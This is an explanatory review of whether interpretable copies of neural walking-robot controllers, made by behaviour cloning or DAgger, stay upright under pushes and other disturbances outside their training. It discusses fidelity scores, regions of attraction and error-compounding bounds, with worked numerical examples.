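# Do interpretable copies of walking-robot controllers stay stable under unfamiliar disturbances?

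## How a walking controller is copied, and what the copy must preserve

In legged robotics, policy distillation means training a simple, readable model (the copy) to reproduce the actions of a neural network (the expert) that already makes a robot walk. Engineers want such copies because nobody can tell why a neural controller produces a given action by reading its weights. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, argue that this makes neural networks a poor fit for uses in which someone must certify the robot's behaviour. Their copies help explain the expert and, in simulation, also control the robot in its place.

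A bad controller can make even a four-legged robot fall. The standards body ISO is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which can include quadrupeds. These robots need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A copy needs to keep the robot upright as well as the expert did when the robot meets something outside the training data.

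### The control loop

A learned controller for a four-legged robot repeats one short calculation about 50 times a second. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes a typical case for the Unitree Go1, a dog-sized robot with 12 motorised joints. The controller is a neural network that takes 48 numbers as input. Twelve describe the body and its task: linear velocity, rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk (which shows how far the robot is leaning) and the operator's speed command. The other 36 are the joint angles, the joint velocities and the network's previous output. The network then outputs 12 numbers, one for each joint. The software multiplies each number by 0.2 and adds the result to that joint's angle in the normal standing pose to get a target angle.

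A faster and much simpler controller beneath the network turns the target into motor torque, usually by the proportional-derivative (PD) rule:

torque = P × (target angle − measured angle) − D × joint velocity

Acero and Li set P to 20 and D to 0.5. A joint at rest 0.1 radians short of its target then receives 2 newton-metres, and the D term brakes it as it speeds up. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), the network runs at 50 Hz and the joint controller at 400 Hz, so the joint controller corrects the torque eight times for each target. Some designs omit the joint controller. The network in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) outputs torques directly, and the software clips them to what the motors can deliver.

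A copy that outputs joint targets replaces only the network in this loop. The joint controller stays and pulls each joint towards the target it receives. It can smooth a bad target but cannot correct it.

### How the expert learns

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error. At each step the simulator returns a numerical reward, and training changes the network's weights to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward two seconds (100 steps) ahead still counts for about 37% of its value. An action that starts a fall therefore loses much of the reward that would have followed. Their reward rises when the robot matches the commanded speed and lifts its feet properly, and falls when the robot leans, uses high torque or has joints at their limits. The joint-position penalty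 has by far the largest weight of any reward term, 100, because controllers from earlier training attempts had hit the limits for single time steps.

Domain randomisation varies the simulated world during training. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that no simulator matches the real machine exactly, and a controller that works across many slightly different simulated robots has a better chance of working on the real one. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained on 4,096 simulated robots at once for about three hours, varying friction, masses, starting states and terrain, and adding a random push every 10 to 15 seconds. They then kicked the physical Go1 three times, harder each time, and it stumbled but did not fall.

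Expert controllers sometimes cope with conditions that were absent from their training. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated walkers either on flat ground or over hurdles, then tested them with altered friction, slope, ground surface and motor strength. The hurdle-trained controllers did notably better in some of these tests. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a real four-legged robot for about two hours on a flat floor, and the resulting gait coped with obstacles it had not encountered in training. A copy may or may not retain this extra robustness, and the copying process does not use the reward that produced it.

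### From expert to copy

Distillation is supervised learning. Researchers record states and the expert's action in each, then fit a simpler model that predicts the action from the state. The usual fit penalizes an error that tips the robot over no more than an equally large error that does no harm.

The simplest procedure is behaviour cloning: run the expert, save the state-action pairs and fit the copy once. Its weakness is that the copy's own actions determine which states come next. A small error moves the robot slightly off the expert's usual path, where the copy had less training data and is likely to err more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) call this a compounding of errors in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the length of the run.

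The same authors proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. Like behaviour cloning, it starts by fitting a copy to expert runs. The copy then controls the robot, alone or taking turns with the expert, and the researchers record what the expert would have done in every state reached. They add these pairs to the earlier data, fit a new copy to the whole collection and repeat. At the end, they keep the version that does best in validation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as gradually shifting the training distribution towards the states that the learner itself brings about. The method suits robots with neural experts, since a network can supply an action for any state with very little computation. The data still contain no expert actions for states that never come up during these runs.

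Two related uses of the word "distillation" can cause confusion. In much of the locomotion literature, both the teacher and the student are neural networks, and the aim is for the student to work without information that only a simulator can provide. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), for example, the student performed slightly below its teacher over 40,000 simulated episodes and largely kept the ability to recover. This is encouraging for distillation in general, but it is little evidence about students restricted to a readable form. In other work, the copy is readable but never controls anything. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses DAgger to produce a decision tree, but the tree is only a surrogate used to explain the original controller.

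### The readable models

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's network has layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and roughly 190,000 adjustable numbers. The models below replace it with something a person can at least partly examine. Each example uses invented numbers and has the model choose a target angle for one hip.

A decision tree chooses its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "If the trunk leans left by more than 5 degrees, set the hip to 0.20 radians; otherwise set it to 0.10." Its output therefore changes in steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports on a tree distilled from a neural controller for an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced upright). The tree was at most seven tests deep, so it had at most 128 distinct outputs. It kept the pole up, but its command switched rapidly between levels, which could wear out real hardware.

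Boosted trees (GBM) add up many small trees, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. If the expert's target is 0.26, the first tree might give 0.20, the second add 0.05 and the third add 0.01. Each tree is readable, but a sum of many is not readable in the same way, and Acero and Li rely largely on scores of how much each input matters.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns one curve per input, plus some tables for pairs of inputs, and adds the values it looks up in them to a baseline. For example, a baseline of 0.10, plus 0.04 from the curve for lean, minus 0.02 from the curve for foot height, gives 0.12. Anyone can plot the curves and see what each input contributes.

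A symbolic policy is a formula, such as target = 0.10 + 0.3 × sin(joint angle) − 0.2 × lean². An evolutionary search builds candidate formulas from a set of operations and keeps those that fit best within a limit on complexity.

The simplest case is a linear policy, which computes each joint's target as a weighted sum of the inputs, such as target = 0.10 + 0.4 × lean + 0.05 × rate of lean. For 48 inputs and 12 joints, it has 588 numbers.

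### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Fidelity measures how closely the copy's actions match the expert's on a set of states. For continuous actions, researchers often report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the copy's mean squared error to the variance of the expert's actions. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always outputs the expert's average action scores 0. Because R² pools all the states, rare ones have little effect on the score. Suppose 1% of the test states are recoveries from a stumble, and the copy's mean squared error on them equals the variance of the expert's actions across the whole test set. If the copy matches the expert exactly on the other 99%, it still scores 0.99.

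Average reward measures how well a controller meets the training objective under the test conditions. It combines speed tracking, smoothness, posture and foot clearance into one number, so a copy's better speed tracking can offset its worse balance. On undisturbed ground, worse balance may not lower the reward at all.

Not falling during a test is closer to what a user cares about. Pratt and Tedrake define stability for a two-legged robot as whether it will fall down, because the standard margins of control engineering are difficult to apply to machines that are nonlinear and keep making and breaking contact with the ground. But a fall count covers only the disturbances tested, so surviving three kicks is evidence only about kicks of roughly the same strength and direction.

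Stability in the control-theory sense concerns what happens after a deviation. A steady gait is a repeating cycle, so one can compare the robot's state at the same point in each step. If small deviations shrink from each step to the next, the gait is locally stable. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues, 2026) formulates this check as linearising the map from step to step and verifying that every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. Local stability does not establish how large a deviation the robot can recover from. That depends on the region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller returns the robot to its intended posture or gait.

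The region of attraction can be tiny. *Control policies for a large region of attraction* (Bhounsule, Zamani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of unpowered mechanical walkers, which can walk down a gentle slope but fall at the slightest disturbance. The paper also describes a larger set, the viability kernel, which contains every state from which a fall can be avoided. Outside this set, neither the expert nor the copy can prevent a fall, so a fair comparison has to take place inside it.

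*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) shows that two controllers can both succeed in training but have regions of attraction of very different sizes. Xu and Tran trained two neural controllers to balance a pole on a cart with the same reward, one in a detailed simulation and one in a simplified one. Both succeeded in simulation. They then ran both in the detailed simulation from 80,979 starting states. The controller trained in that simulation stabilised about 57% of them, and the other about 20%. The percentages depend on how the starting states were chosen, since they clustered around known successes, but the gap is large. On the physical cart, the weaker controller never settled properly in five undisturbed runs, while the stronger one recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The experiment is not evidence about distillation, because neither controller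 was a copy of the other.

In practice, researchers estimate that region for a whole quadruped by sampling, disturbing the robot and checking whether it recovers, because computing the region directly is too hard. According to Madabushi and colleagues, sum-of-squares programming, one of the main methods for computing it, typically stops being practical at around ten state variables. The Go1 has 18 degrees of freedom, and so 36 state variables (positions and velocities).

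### Disturbances, and what counts as unfamiliar

Disturbances enter the control loop at different points. The table lists five classes of disturbance alongside the ranges in which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained their expert.

| Disturbance | What it changes | Range in the expert's training |
|---|---|---|
| Push | The robot's velocity, suddenly | Velocity reset to between −1 and 1 m/s |
| Mass or friction | The effect of a given action | Link masses × 0.8 to 1.3; foot friction 0.4 to 1.1 |
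| Sensor error | The inputs, while the robot itself may be fine | Noise levels of 0.01 to 0.1, depending on the sensor |
| Command | Three of the inputs | −2 to 3 m/s forward, ±1.5 m/s sideways, ±1.5 rad/s turning |
| Terrain | When and where the feet meet the ground | Low boxes and bumpy patches, gradually rougher |

Whether a disturbance is out-of-distribution depends on the data a controller was trained on. For this expert, a push that adds half a metre per second to the robot's velocity is routine, but a sensor stuck at one value is unfamiliar. A copy is trained on its own data, usually far less of it, so a disturbance that is routine for one controller may be new to the other.

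In Acero and Li's study, each expert trained on about 205 hours of simulated walking, with forward commands between −1 and 1 m/s and turning commands of up to 1 rad/s either way. Each copy learned from 10 minutes, less than a thousandth as much, with forward commands of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 m/s. Only the expert's training therefore covered commands to walk backwards, such as at 0.5 m/s. If the copy fell when given that command, the cause might be the model's interpretable form or just the missing data, and each would need a different remedy. A disturbance new to both controllers would test whether the copy inherits the expert's ability to generalise.

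### What has to survive the copying

For safety, the robot should stay upright, return to its gait after a disturbance, and keep its joints and motors within their limits. If it staggers on instead of regaining its gait, the next disturbance may bring it down. The limits are hardest to keep during a recovery, when the controller may command large, fast movements. The expert learned to stay within them from penalties that the copy never receives, so the copy stays within them only as far as it imitates the expert well. Clipping the copy's commands protects the motors, but a clipped command may be too weak to prevent a fall.

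There are three views on whether distillation preserves these behaviours. The first is that a copy can replace its expert if it matches the expert closely and walks as well. Critics reply that a close match in familiar states doesn't ensure good behaviour in unfamiliar ones, which is where a push takes the robot. The third view is that resemblance to the expert doesn't matter, and engineers should instead use the copy's simplicity to prove directly that it is safe.

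## The case that a transparent copy can replace its expert

When an interpretable copy replaces a neural controller, the rules an engineer reads are the rules that move the robot. If the network stays in control and the copy is only used to explain it, the copy may misdescribe what the network does. Replacing the network requires a copy that can make the robot walk, and Acero and Li provide the best evidence that this is possible. To their knowledge, they were the first to show that interpretable models can control a walking robot.

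Acero and Li had reason to expect success because the networks in locomotion research are small, usually with two to five hidden layers, so the rule that such a network has learned may have a simpler equivalent. Reinforcement learning cannot easily find that simpler rule directly, because the usual algorithms improve a controller through many tiny changes to its numbers, and a decision tree's yes-or-no tests do not change gradually. They therefore trained networks first and then copied them.

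### Taking turns with the expert

The experts controlled a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Each expert had one gait: walk, trot, pace or bound. Their training method comes from *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024) and defines a gait by the order in which the feet should touch the ground. In a trot, for example, diagonally opposite feet lift together. A small state machine tracks the next pose in the sequence. The controller's inputs include the machine's current state and the number of time steps since that state last changed, which together act as a clock for the stride.

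Each expert's 205 hours of training amounted to about 37 million time steps across 1,024 simulated robots. The 10 minutes of distillation data for each gait came from 30 episodes of 1,000 steps (20 seconds) each. The procedure is a modified DAgger:

1. Divide the episode number by four and round up to get n. It is 1 for the first four episodes, 2 for the next four, and 8 for the last two.
2. Run the robot. On every n-th step, carry out the expert's action. On all other steps, carry out the copy's.
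3. For every state reached, record the action the expert would choose, whichever controller acted.
4. Add these pairs to the data from earlier episodes, refit the copy to everything, and begin the next episode.

In the first four episodes the expert supplies every action, so the data are the same as in behaviour cloning. The two controllers then alternate, and by the end the copy supplies seven of every eight actions. Over the whole procedure it supplies about 65% of them. The forward command changes with each episode, cycling through all four speeds (0 to 0.75 m/s) before n rises. The procedure stops after 30 episodes, so the last stage covers only two of the speeds.

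Acero and Li alternated control between the expert and the copy because DAgger without alternation gave them poor controllers with unstable gaits. They write that many more episodes might have solved the problem, but that running them may have been impractical. A plausible explanation is that an early copy running alone soon falls, and the expert's actions during a fall teach it little about walking. When the expert acts on every second or third step, the robot stays near its gait while the copy's errors move it slightly off. The data then contain many small deviations, each paired with the expert's correction. The drawback is that large deviations become rare, because the expert keeps preventing them.

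### How well the copies walked

Acero and Li set aside 20% of the data to measure fidelity, then ran each copy in simulation without the expert. The table gives R² for each gait and the result of running the copy alone.

| Copy | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound | Without the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Stable for the full test |
| EBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Stable for the full test |
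| Formula | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Failed within a couple of gait cycles |

The boosted trees earned over 10% more reward than the expert at walking. Both the boosted trees and the EBMs earned about 3% more than the expert at trotting, 2% more at pacing and nearly 7% more at bounding. The copies with high fidelity walked at least as well as their experts, while those with low fidelity could not walk, which is close to an ideal result for the view that a good copy can replace its expert.

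The formulas may have failed partly because the search for them ran for only 20 rounds. Acero and Li think a longer search might do better, so the failure does not rule out a working formula. The table also does not show how much fidelity is enough, because no copy scored between 0.74 and 0.95.

The extra reward is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Acero and Li attribute it mostly to closer tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate, which may mask worse balance. When the expert acted on every second step, their formulas and the expert together earned 12% more than the expert alone at pacing and 10% more at bounding, but the formulas could not keep either gait going by themselves.

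### Does running alone count as an unfamiliar condition?

Supporters of this view argue that the copies have already handled one unfamiliar condition. During distillation, a copy never acted for more than seven steps in a row (0.14 seconds) before the expert took a turn, but in the final test it acted on every step. The boosted trees and EBMs coped with this setting, although Acero and Li point out that the distillation data contained no example of it.

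This is evidence about compounding error, since over a full episode without the expert, errors would have time to build up and make the robot fall. The test can detect this failure, because the formulas' rewards fell quickly once the expert acted less often than every sixth step in walking and trotting, or every fourth step in pacing and bounding. Boosted trees and EBMs generally kept their performance however rarely the expert acted, so they can apparently correct the small deviations they cause.

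However, the test changed only which controller acted and did not expose the robot to a new disturbance. An accurate copy running alone should pass through much the same states as it did when the expert supplied one action in eight, since the two would usually have chosen nearly the same action. A push, by contrast, can change the trunk's velocity by half a metre per second almost at once, and so put the robot in a state that the copy's own errors would not produce. The result supports the claim that the copy is stable near the normal gait, but Acero and Li did not measure how far from that gait the stability extends.

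### The weight on previous actions

The boosted trees' reliance on the previous action is a specific reason to worry about unfamiliar conditions. Acero and Li ranked the trees' inputs in two ways, by how much the branches depend on each input and by the effect of shuffling its values. In both rankings, the most important input was usually the previous action, meaning the joint targets from one step earlier. For the walking gait's hip joints, for instance, it was the previous hip target. The state machine and its step counter often came next. The pacing gait was a partial exception, with foot height also near the top. The EBMs had different rankings, so this pattern may not apply to them.

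Relying heavily on the previous action makes sense in steady walking. Joint targets usually change little in a fiftieth of a second, so the last target and the position in the stride nearly determine the next one. A copy could therefore reach a high R² largely by continuing the rhythm of the stride. But when the robot is pushed, the previous action doesn't yet reflect the push, which appears first in the measurements of the joints, feet and trunk. A copy that responds too weakly to those measurements could match the expert in ordinary walking and still react too little when pushed.

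The rankings cannot show whether these copies have that flaw, because they summarise a whole dataset. An input that matters only during a stumble would get a low score even if the copy used it well.

A study of a different simulated robot shows how an average can hide such an input. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) examines a neural controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. The researchers recorded 5,000 steps, grouped the states into ten phases of the stride, and fitted a separate set of EBMs to the expert's actions in each phase. After one airborne phase, the runner went straight into its next normal stride in 276 of 546 cases. In another 244, it went through an extra landing and jump, starting from a posture that leaned further back. The body's pitch rate had a notably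 stronger influence on the joint torques in the cases with the extra jump. Yasui and colleagues argue that averaging over whole episodes, as Acero and Li did, would probably have missed this difference.

Yasui and colleagues' EBMs matched the expert less closely, with R² between 0.61 and 0.90. The lowest value came from the phase when the front leg lands. The researchers attribute it to smooth curves that cannot follow the brief forces of impact, and they consider the match good enough for explanation. They did not run the EBMs as controllers or apply any disturbance, so the study is not direct evidence for or against replacing the expert.

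The A1 copies may have had higher R² scores partly because their inputs included the previous action. HalfCheetah's 17 inputs do not include it, so its EBMs had to predict each torque from the body's position and motion alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differ in robot, training algorithm and type of output (torques for HalfCheetah, joint targets for the A1). Refitting the A1 copies without the previous action would show directly how much their fidelity depends on it.

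### What the A1 study left out

Acero and Li report no tests with pushes, payloads or rough terrain, and none on a physical robot. This gap is notable because they built on the method of DeFazio and colleagues, who trained their controllers on hilly ground with varying friction, external pushes and noisy observations. Acero and Li do not say which of these conditions were active when they distilled or evaluated their copies.

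The copies had very few examples of recovering from a push, and none if the pushes were off. If a push came every 10 to 15 seconds, the rate Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used for the Go1, an expert would have trained on at least 49,000 pushes in 205 hours, and its copy on a few dozen in 10 minutes.

Undisturbed walking is also too easy a test to distinguish a robust controller from a fragile one. DeFazio and colleagues ran their controllers for 20,000 seconds on each of six terrains and counted falls. There were no falls on flat ground in any gait, but on a steep downhill slope, the four gaits that Acero and Li later copied averaged between 4.5 and 6.8 falls. A copy can therefore at best match this kind of expert on flat ground, however much the two differ on a slope. Testing experts and copies on the same six terrains would have been a natural next step.

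The fidelity scores have a related weakness. The held-out 20% came from the same 30 episodes as the training data, and successive states are only 0.02 seconds apart. If the split was random, almost every test state was nearly identical to one in the training set. An R² of 0.98 would then show that the copy can interpolate between nearby states in those runs, which is much easier than predicting the expert's response to a new situation. Holding out whole episodes, or one of the four speeds, would have been a harder test.

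The copies also learned from a much narrower range of commands than their experts. The paper mentions no turning commands in the distillation runs and does not specify the commands used in the final evaluation. It is therefore unknown whether the copies can walk backwards or turn sharply, even without a disturbance.

The controller as a whole is also not fully transparent. The copies take estimates of the trunk's velocity and the forces on the feet from a separate learned model, which Acero and Li did not distil. If that model makes a large error during a push, even a readable copy will act on the wrong numbers. There are also many boosted trees, because Acero and Li used the default settings of a standard software library, which build 100 trees per output, or about 1,200 for 12 joints.

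### Later copies of simulated robots

Later, broader comparisons suggest that smaller models have more trouble matching the expert's reward. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of neural experts for a range of control tasks. The copies were linear policies, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks, and all were tested without disturbances. On simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, they scored well below their experts on average, although some readable ones reached the score at which HalfCheetah counts as solved. Copies made with DAgger did better than those made by behaviour cloning, which supports Acero and Li's decision to let the copy help control the robot.

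Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, give figures for individual robots. They distilled each expert into a single tree with at most 1,024 end points:

| Simulated robot | Expert's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The HalfCheetah tree earns only 56% of its expert's reward but still passes 4,800, the usual threshold for "solved". A copy can therefore count as solving the task while earning much less reward than its expert.

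Walker2d, a two-legged walker, is the most relevant test of balance because a fall ends the episode. The tree lost the largest share of its expert's reward there, and its results varied far more from run to run. Early falls in some runs would produce this pattern, but Ringer and Tokic do not report falls. They think the limit on tree size probably explains the poor results on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. If so, recovering the reward would require a larger tree, which would be harder to read. They did not apply any disturbances either.

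Ringer and Tokic's main contribution is a method for shrinking such trees. The method runs the tree, counts how often each branch is used, and tries removing the least used branches first. It keeps a removal only if the reward stays high enough, because they found that some rarely used branches are crucial. But the runs used to measure reward contain no pushes. A branch that matters only after a push would be rarely used and would seem to contribute nothing, so the method could delete a branch the robot needs for recovery. Including pushes in those runs would reduce this risk.

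The pole-balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* matched its expert's reward, lasting the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. That task has only four basic inputs and one output, and the study did not compare how the tree and its expert respond to a push.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how often a legged robot falls when pushed under a neural expert's control and under an interpretable copy's. The closest is *SAC-Loco*, which compares a teacher with its student, but the student is also a neural network. With forces of up to 300 newtons, the teacher stayed up after 99.78% of disturbances and the student after 99.71%. Between 300 and 600 newtons, the figures were 93.81% and 90.77%, so the student failed about 50% more often than the teacher.

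Part of that gap may arise because the teacher had direct access to the force on the robot and the student did not. But the student had advantages that Acero and Li's copies lacked. It learned from the reward as well as from the teacher's actions, its inputs covered the previous 20 time steps, and its training included forces of up to 700 newtons along each horizontal axis. Even so, the results show why matching the teacher under easy conditions is not enough to establish that a copy can replace it. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for boosted trees and EBMs.

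## The case that agreement on familiar states does not protect a pushed robot

Without push tests, confidence in boosted trees and EBMs as controllers depends on how closely they match their experts in ordinary walking. Critics argue that this match is weak evidence of how closely they will match under any other distribution of states, where feedback can turn a small difference from the expert into a fall.

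### How far an average carries over

A fidelity score does put some limit on the copy's error in new conditions. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no states in common. For any error that is never negative:

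average error in new conditions ≤ average error in old conditions + maximum error × total variation distance

The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which probability moves from states where the copy makes no error to states where its error is largest. Ross and colleagues use a similar step in their analysis of DAgger to account for the difference between the states a copy reaches alone and those it reaches with the expert's help.

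Suppose a copy's joint targets are off by 0.01 radians on average in undisturbed walking, and never by more than 0.5 radians in any state. Someone then pushes the robot so often that it spends 10% of its time in states that undisturbed walking never produces. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the average error could be as high as 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06 radians, six times the original figure. In the half-second after a push, nearly every state may be unfamiliar. The distance is then close to 1, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.5 radians, which is no lower than the maximum error already assumed.

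The formula can be too pessimistic because total variation distance ignores how close the new states are to the old ones. If the data stop at a lean of 5.0 degrees, a lean of 5.1 degrees counts as entirely new, although most copies would treat the two similarly. But the formula also requires the copy's maximum error, which cannot be established from any test set because the worst state may be missing from it. Improving a copy's fidelity in ordinary walking reduces only the formula's first term.

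### When errors lead to more errors

The formula treats the new states as fixed, but a robot's controller helps to produce them. Ross and colleagues give bounds that include this feedback. A run lasts T steps, and each step has a penalty between 0 (such as for walking well) and 1 (for lying on the ground). For behaviour cloning, let ε be the probability that the copy's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from the expert's runs. The copy's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps.

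For DAgger, after enough rounds, the limit is uTε plus a constant. ε is the error on states from DAgger's own training runs, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the expert recovers within a few steps, but it may be as large as T if one wrong action can cause a fall that the expert cannot undo. In that case, the limit is no better than the one for cloning.

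Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) add an intermediate case in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. If no state is more than C times as common in the copy's runs as in the expert's, cloning adds a cost of at most TCuε. The table compares the three limits for a run of 1,000 steps (20 seconds at 50 Hz), with invented values of ε = 0.001, u = 5 and C = 50.

| Method | Limit on the extra cost | Value in the example |
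|---|---|---|
| Cloning, worst case | T²ε | 1,000 |
| Cloning, when the expert's runs cover the copy's states | TCuε | 250 |
| DAgger | uTε, plus a constant | 5, plus a constant |

A run of 1,000 steps cannot cost more than 1,000, so the first row guarantees nothing.

These are limits, not predictions, and Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on the usual benchmarks. They attribute this to the learner in those tests being able to represent the expert exactly, so enough data removed nearly all the error. Interpretable copies often lack this advantage, because a short formula or a small tree is simpler than the network by design. According to Spencer and colleagues, the hardest case is a copy too simple to represent the expert that can also reach states the expert never visits. C is then infinite, and more recordings of the expert cannot rule out compounding errors.

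Ross and colleagues trained controllers to copy a human driver in a racing game where the kart could fall off a floating track. A cloned controller did not fall less often as it learned from more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling after 15 rounds.

DAgger's guarantee applies only to the system used in the training runs, because Ross and colleagues define a controller's distribution of states as the one it produces in that system. If someone straps a heavy load to the robot, the same copy produces a different distribution, on which nobody has measured ε. If the training runs include pushes, the guarantee extends to pushes of the same kind and frequency, but it still covers only an average, and recoveries may be a small part of that average.

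### A worked example

A system with one variable is enough to show how a copy can be perfect in normal running and much weaker after a push. Let x be how far a machine has tipped from upright, in arbitrary units, and u the correcting action. At each step,

new x = 1.2x + u

With no action, the lean x grows by 20% per step. The expert applies u = −0.9x, but its motor cannot deliver more than 2 in either direction. While the lean is small, each step reduces it to 0.3x.

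The copy learned from runs in which x stayed between −1 and 1, and it matches the expert perfectly in that range. Outside the range, the copy keeps pushing back with a force of 0.9, the value it learned at the edge, much as a decision tree would.

In normal running, the two controllers behave identically. Suppose each step also adds a random jolt of up to 0.7 in either direction. Under either controller, a lean of at most 1 shrinks to at most 0.3 before the jolt, so it never exceeds 1 afterwards. The copy's R² is exactly 1, and its reward equals the expert's. DAgger would not help, because the copy running alone never reaches a lean greater than 1, so the expert never provides an action for one.

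The expert and the copy respond differently to large pushes. When the expert's motor is at its limit, the new x is 1.2x − 2, which is smaller than x only if x is below 10. The copy's new x is 1.2x − 0.9, which is smaller than x only if x is below 4.5. The expert therefore recovers from any push below 10, but the copy recovers only from pushes below 4.5. No controller with the same motor could recover from a push of 10 or more, so the expert's region of attraction is as large as possible, and the copy's is less than half as large.

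The next table follows a push to 5, with the jolts switched off.

| Steps after the push | x under the expert | x under the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 5.22 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 5.36 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 5.54 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 5.74 |

At x = 5, the lean is about to grow by 1. The expert pushes back with 2, which is more than enough, but the copy pushes back with only 0.9. This leaves a shortfall of 0.1, which grows by 20% at every step. The expert could still save the machine if it took over during the first 13 steps, but at step 14 x passes 10 and the machine can no longer be saved.

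A test set that includes pushes could still hide the problem. The copy's R² is about 0.975 on the states from a long run under the expert, with jolts spread evenly between −0.7 and 0.7 and one push to 5 every 1,000 steps. Acero and Li's boosted trees score in the same range. Running alone, the copy would fail after about four in five of these pushes and survive the rest only because the jolts happened to help.

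The example shows that such a loss is possible, but not that it is common. The result depends on how the copy extrapolates. This copy's output is constant outside its data, whereas a linear copy fitted to the same data and driving the same motor would match the expert everywhere.

### Small errors can grow exponentially

The cloning and DAgger limits above count how often the copy's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for a choice between braking and accelerating, but a copy's joint target will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so even an excellent copy counts as wrong nearly all the time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead, and finds that errors can then compound much faster than T².

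The systems studied seem easy to control, because the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. The expert is smooth, meaning its action changes gradually with the state, and the copy must be smooth too. The copy must also choose its action from the current state alone, and any random noise in that choice must have the same distribution in every state. The learner gets recordings of the expert but not the rule by which the system moves.

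Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some systems of this kind, a copy can have a small error on the expert's states but a much larger error when it controls the system. The ratio of the second error to the first grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the copy's output is allowed to change. 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every learning method that uses only the recordings, because it depends on the kind of copy.

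The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings and need opposite corrections. Here is the core of it with numbers filled in. Each system has two variables, p and q, and two actions, u and v:

| | New p | New q |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.6p + 0.2q + v |
| System B | −0.9p + 0.6q + u | 0.2q + v |

Both systems settle if left alone. In system A, p would grow by itself, but a positive p soon makes q negative, which pulls p back.

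Each system has its own expert, which sends p to zero in one step. Both experts include −0.6q in u to cancel the effect of q on p. The expert in system A also adds −1.4p to u, and the expert in system B adds 0.9p. In this part of the proof, every recording starts with p = 0 and the expert keeps it there, so both sets of recordings show only q shrinking and an action of −0.6q.

A copy has to reproduce that −0.6q, which removes the pull that kept system A stable. The recordings contain no example of how to respond when p is not zero. Near zero, a smooth copy's response is roughly a × p for some number a, so each step multiplies p by 1.4 + a in system A or by −0.9 + a in system B. These two factors differ by 2.3, so at least one of them is 1.15 or more in size. In that system, any small error in p grows by at least 15% per step. The full construction also has a region where the expert's action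 follows a curve that limited data cannot determine exactly, and the copy's small error there initially moves p away from zero.

In this example, the expert prevents one kind of deviation so well that its recordings never show how to correct it. A walking expert that rarely leans sideways could leave the same gap in its copy's training data.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained copies on a system built this way. In one training run, the copy's error on held-out expert data fell while its control of the system got worse. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned controllers because the system is stable without control.

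A stronger result covers systems that are unstable without control. The gap can then grow as 2^H, again up to a ceiling, and no copy avoids this, even one that is jagged, random or able to remember the whole run. In the worst case, recordings of the expert are not enough to learn from. The proof needs a system with many variables, and their number rises slowly with the length of the run.

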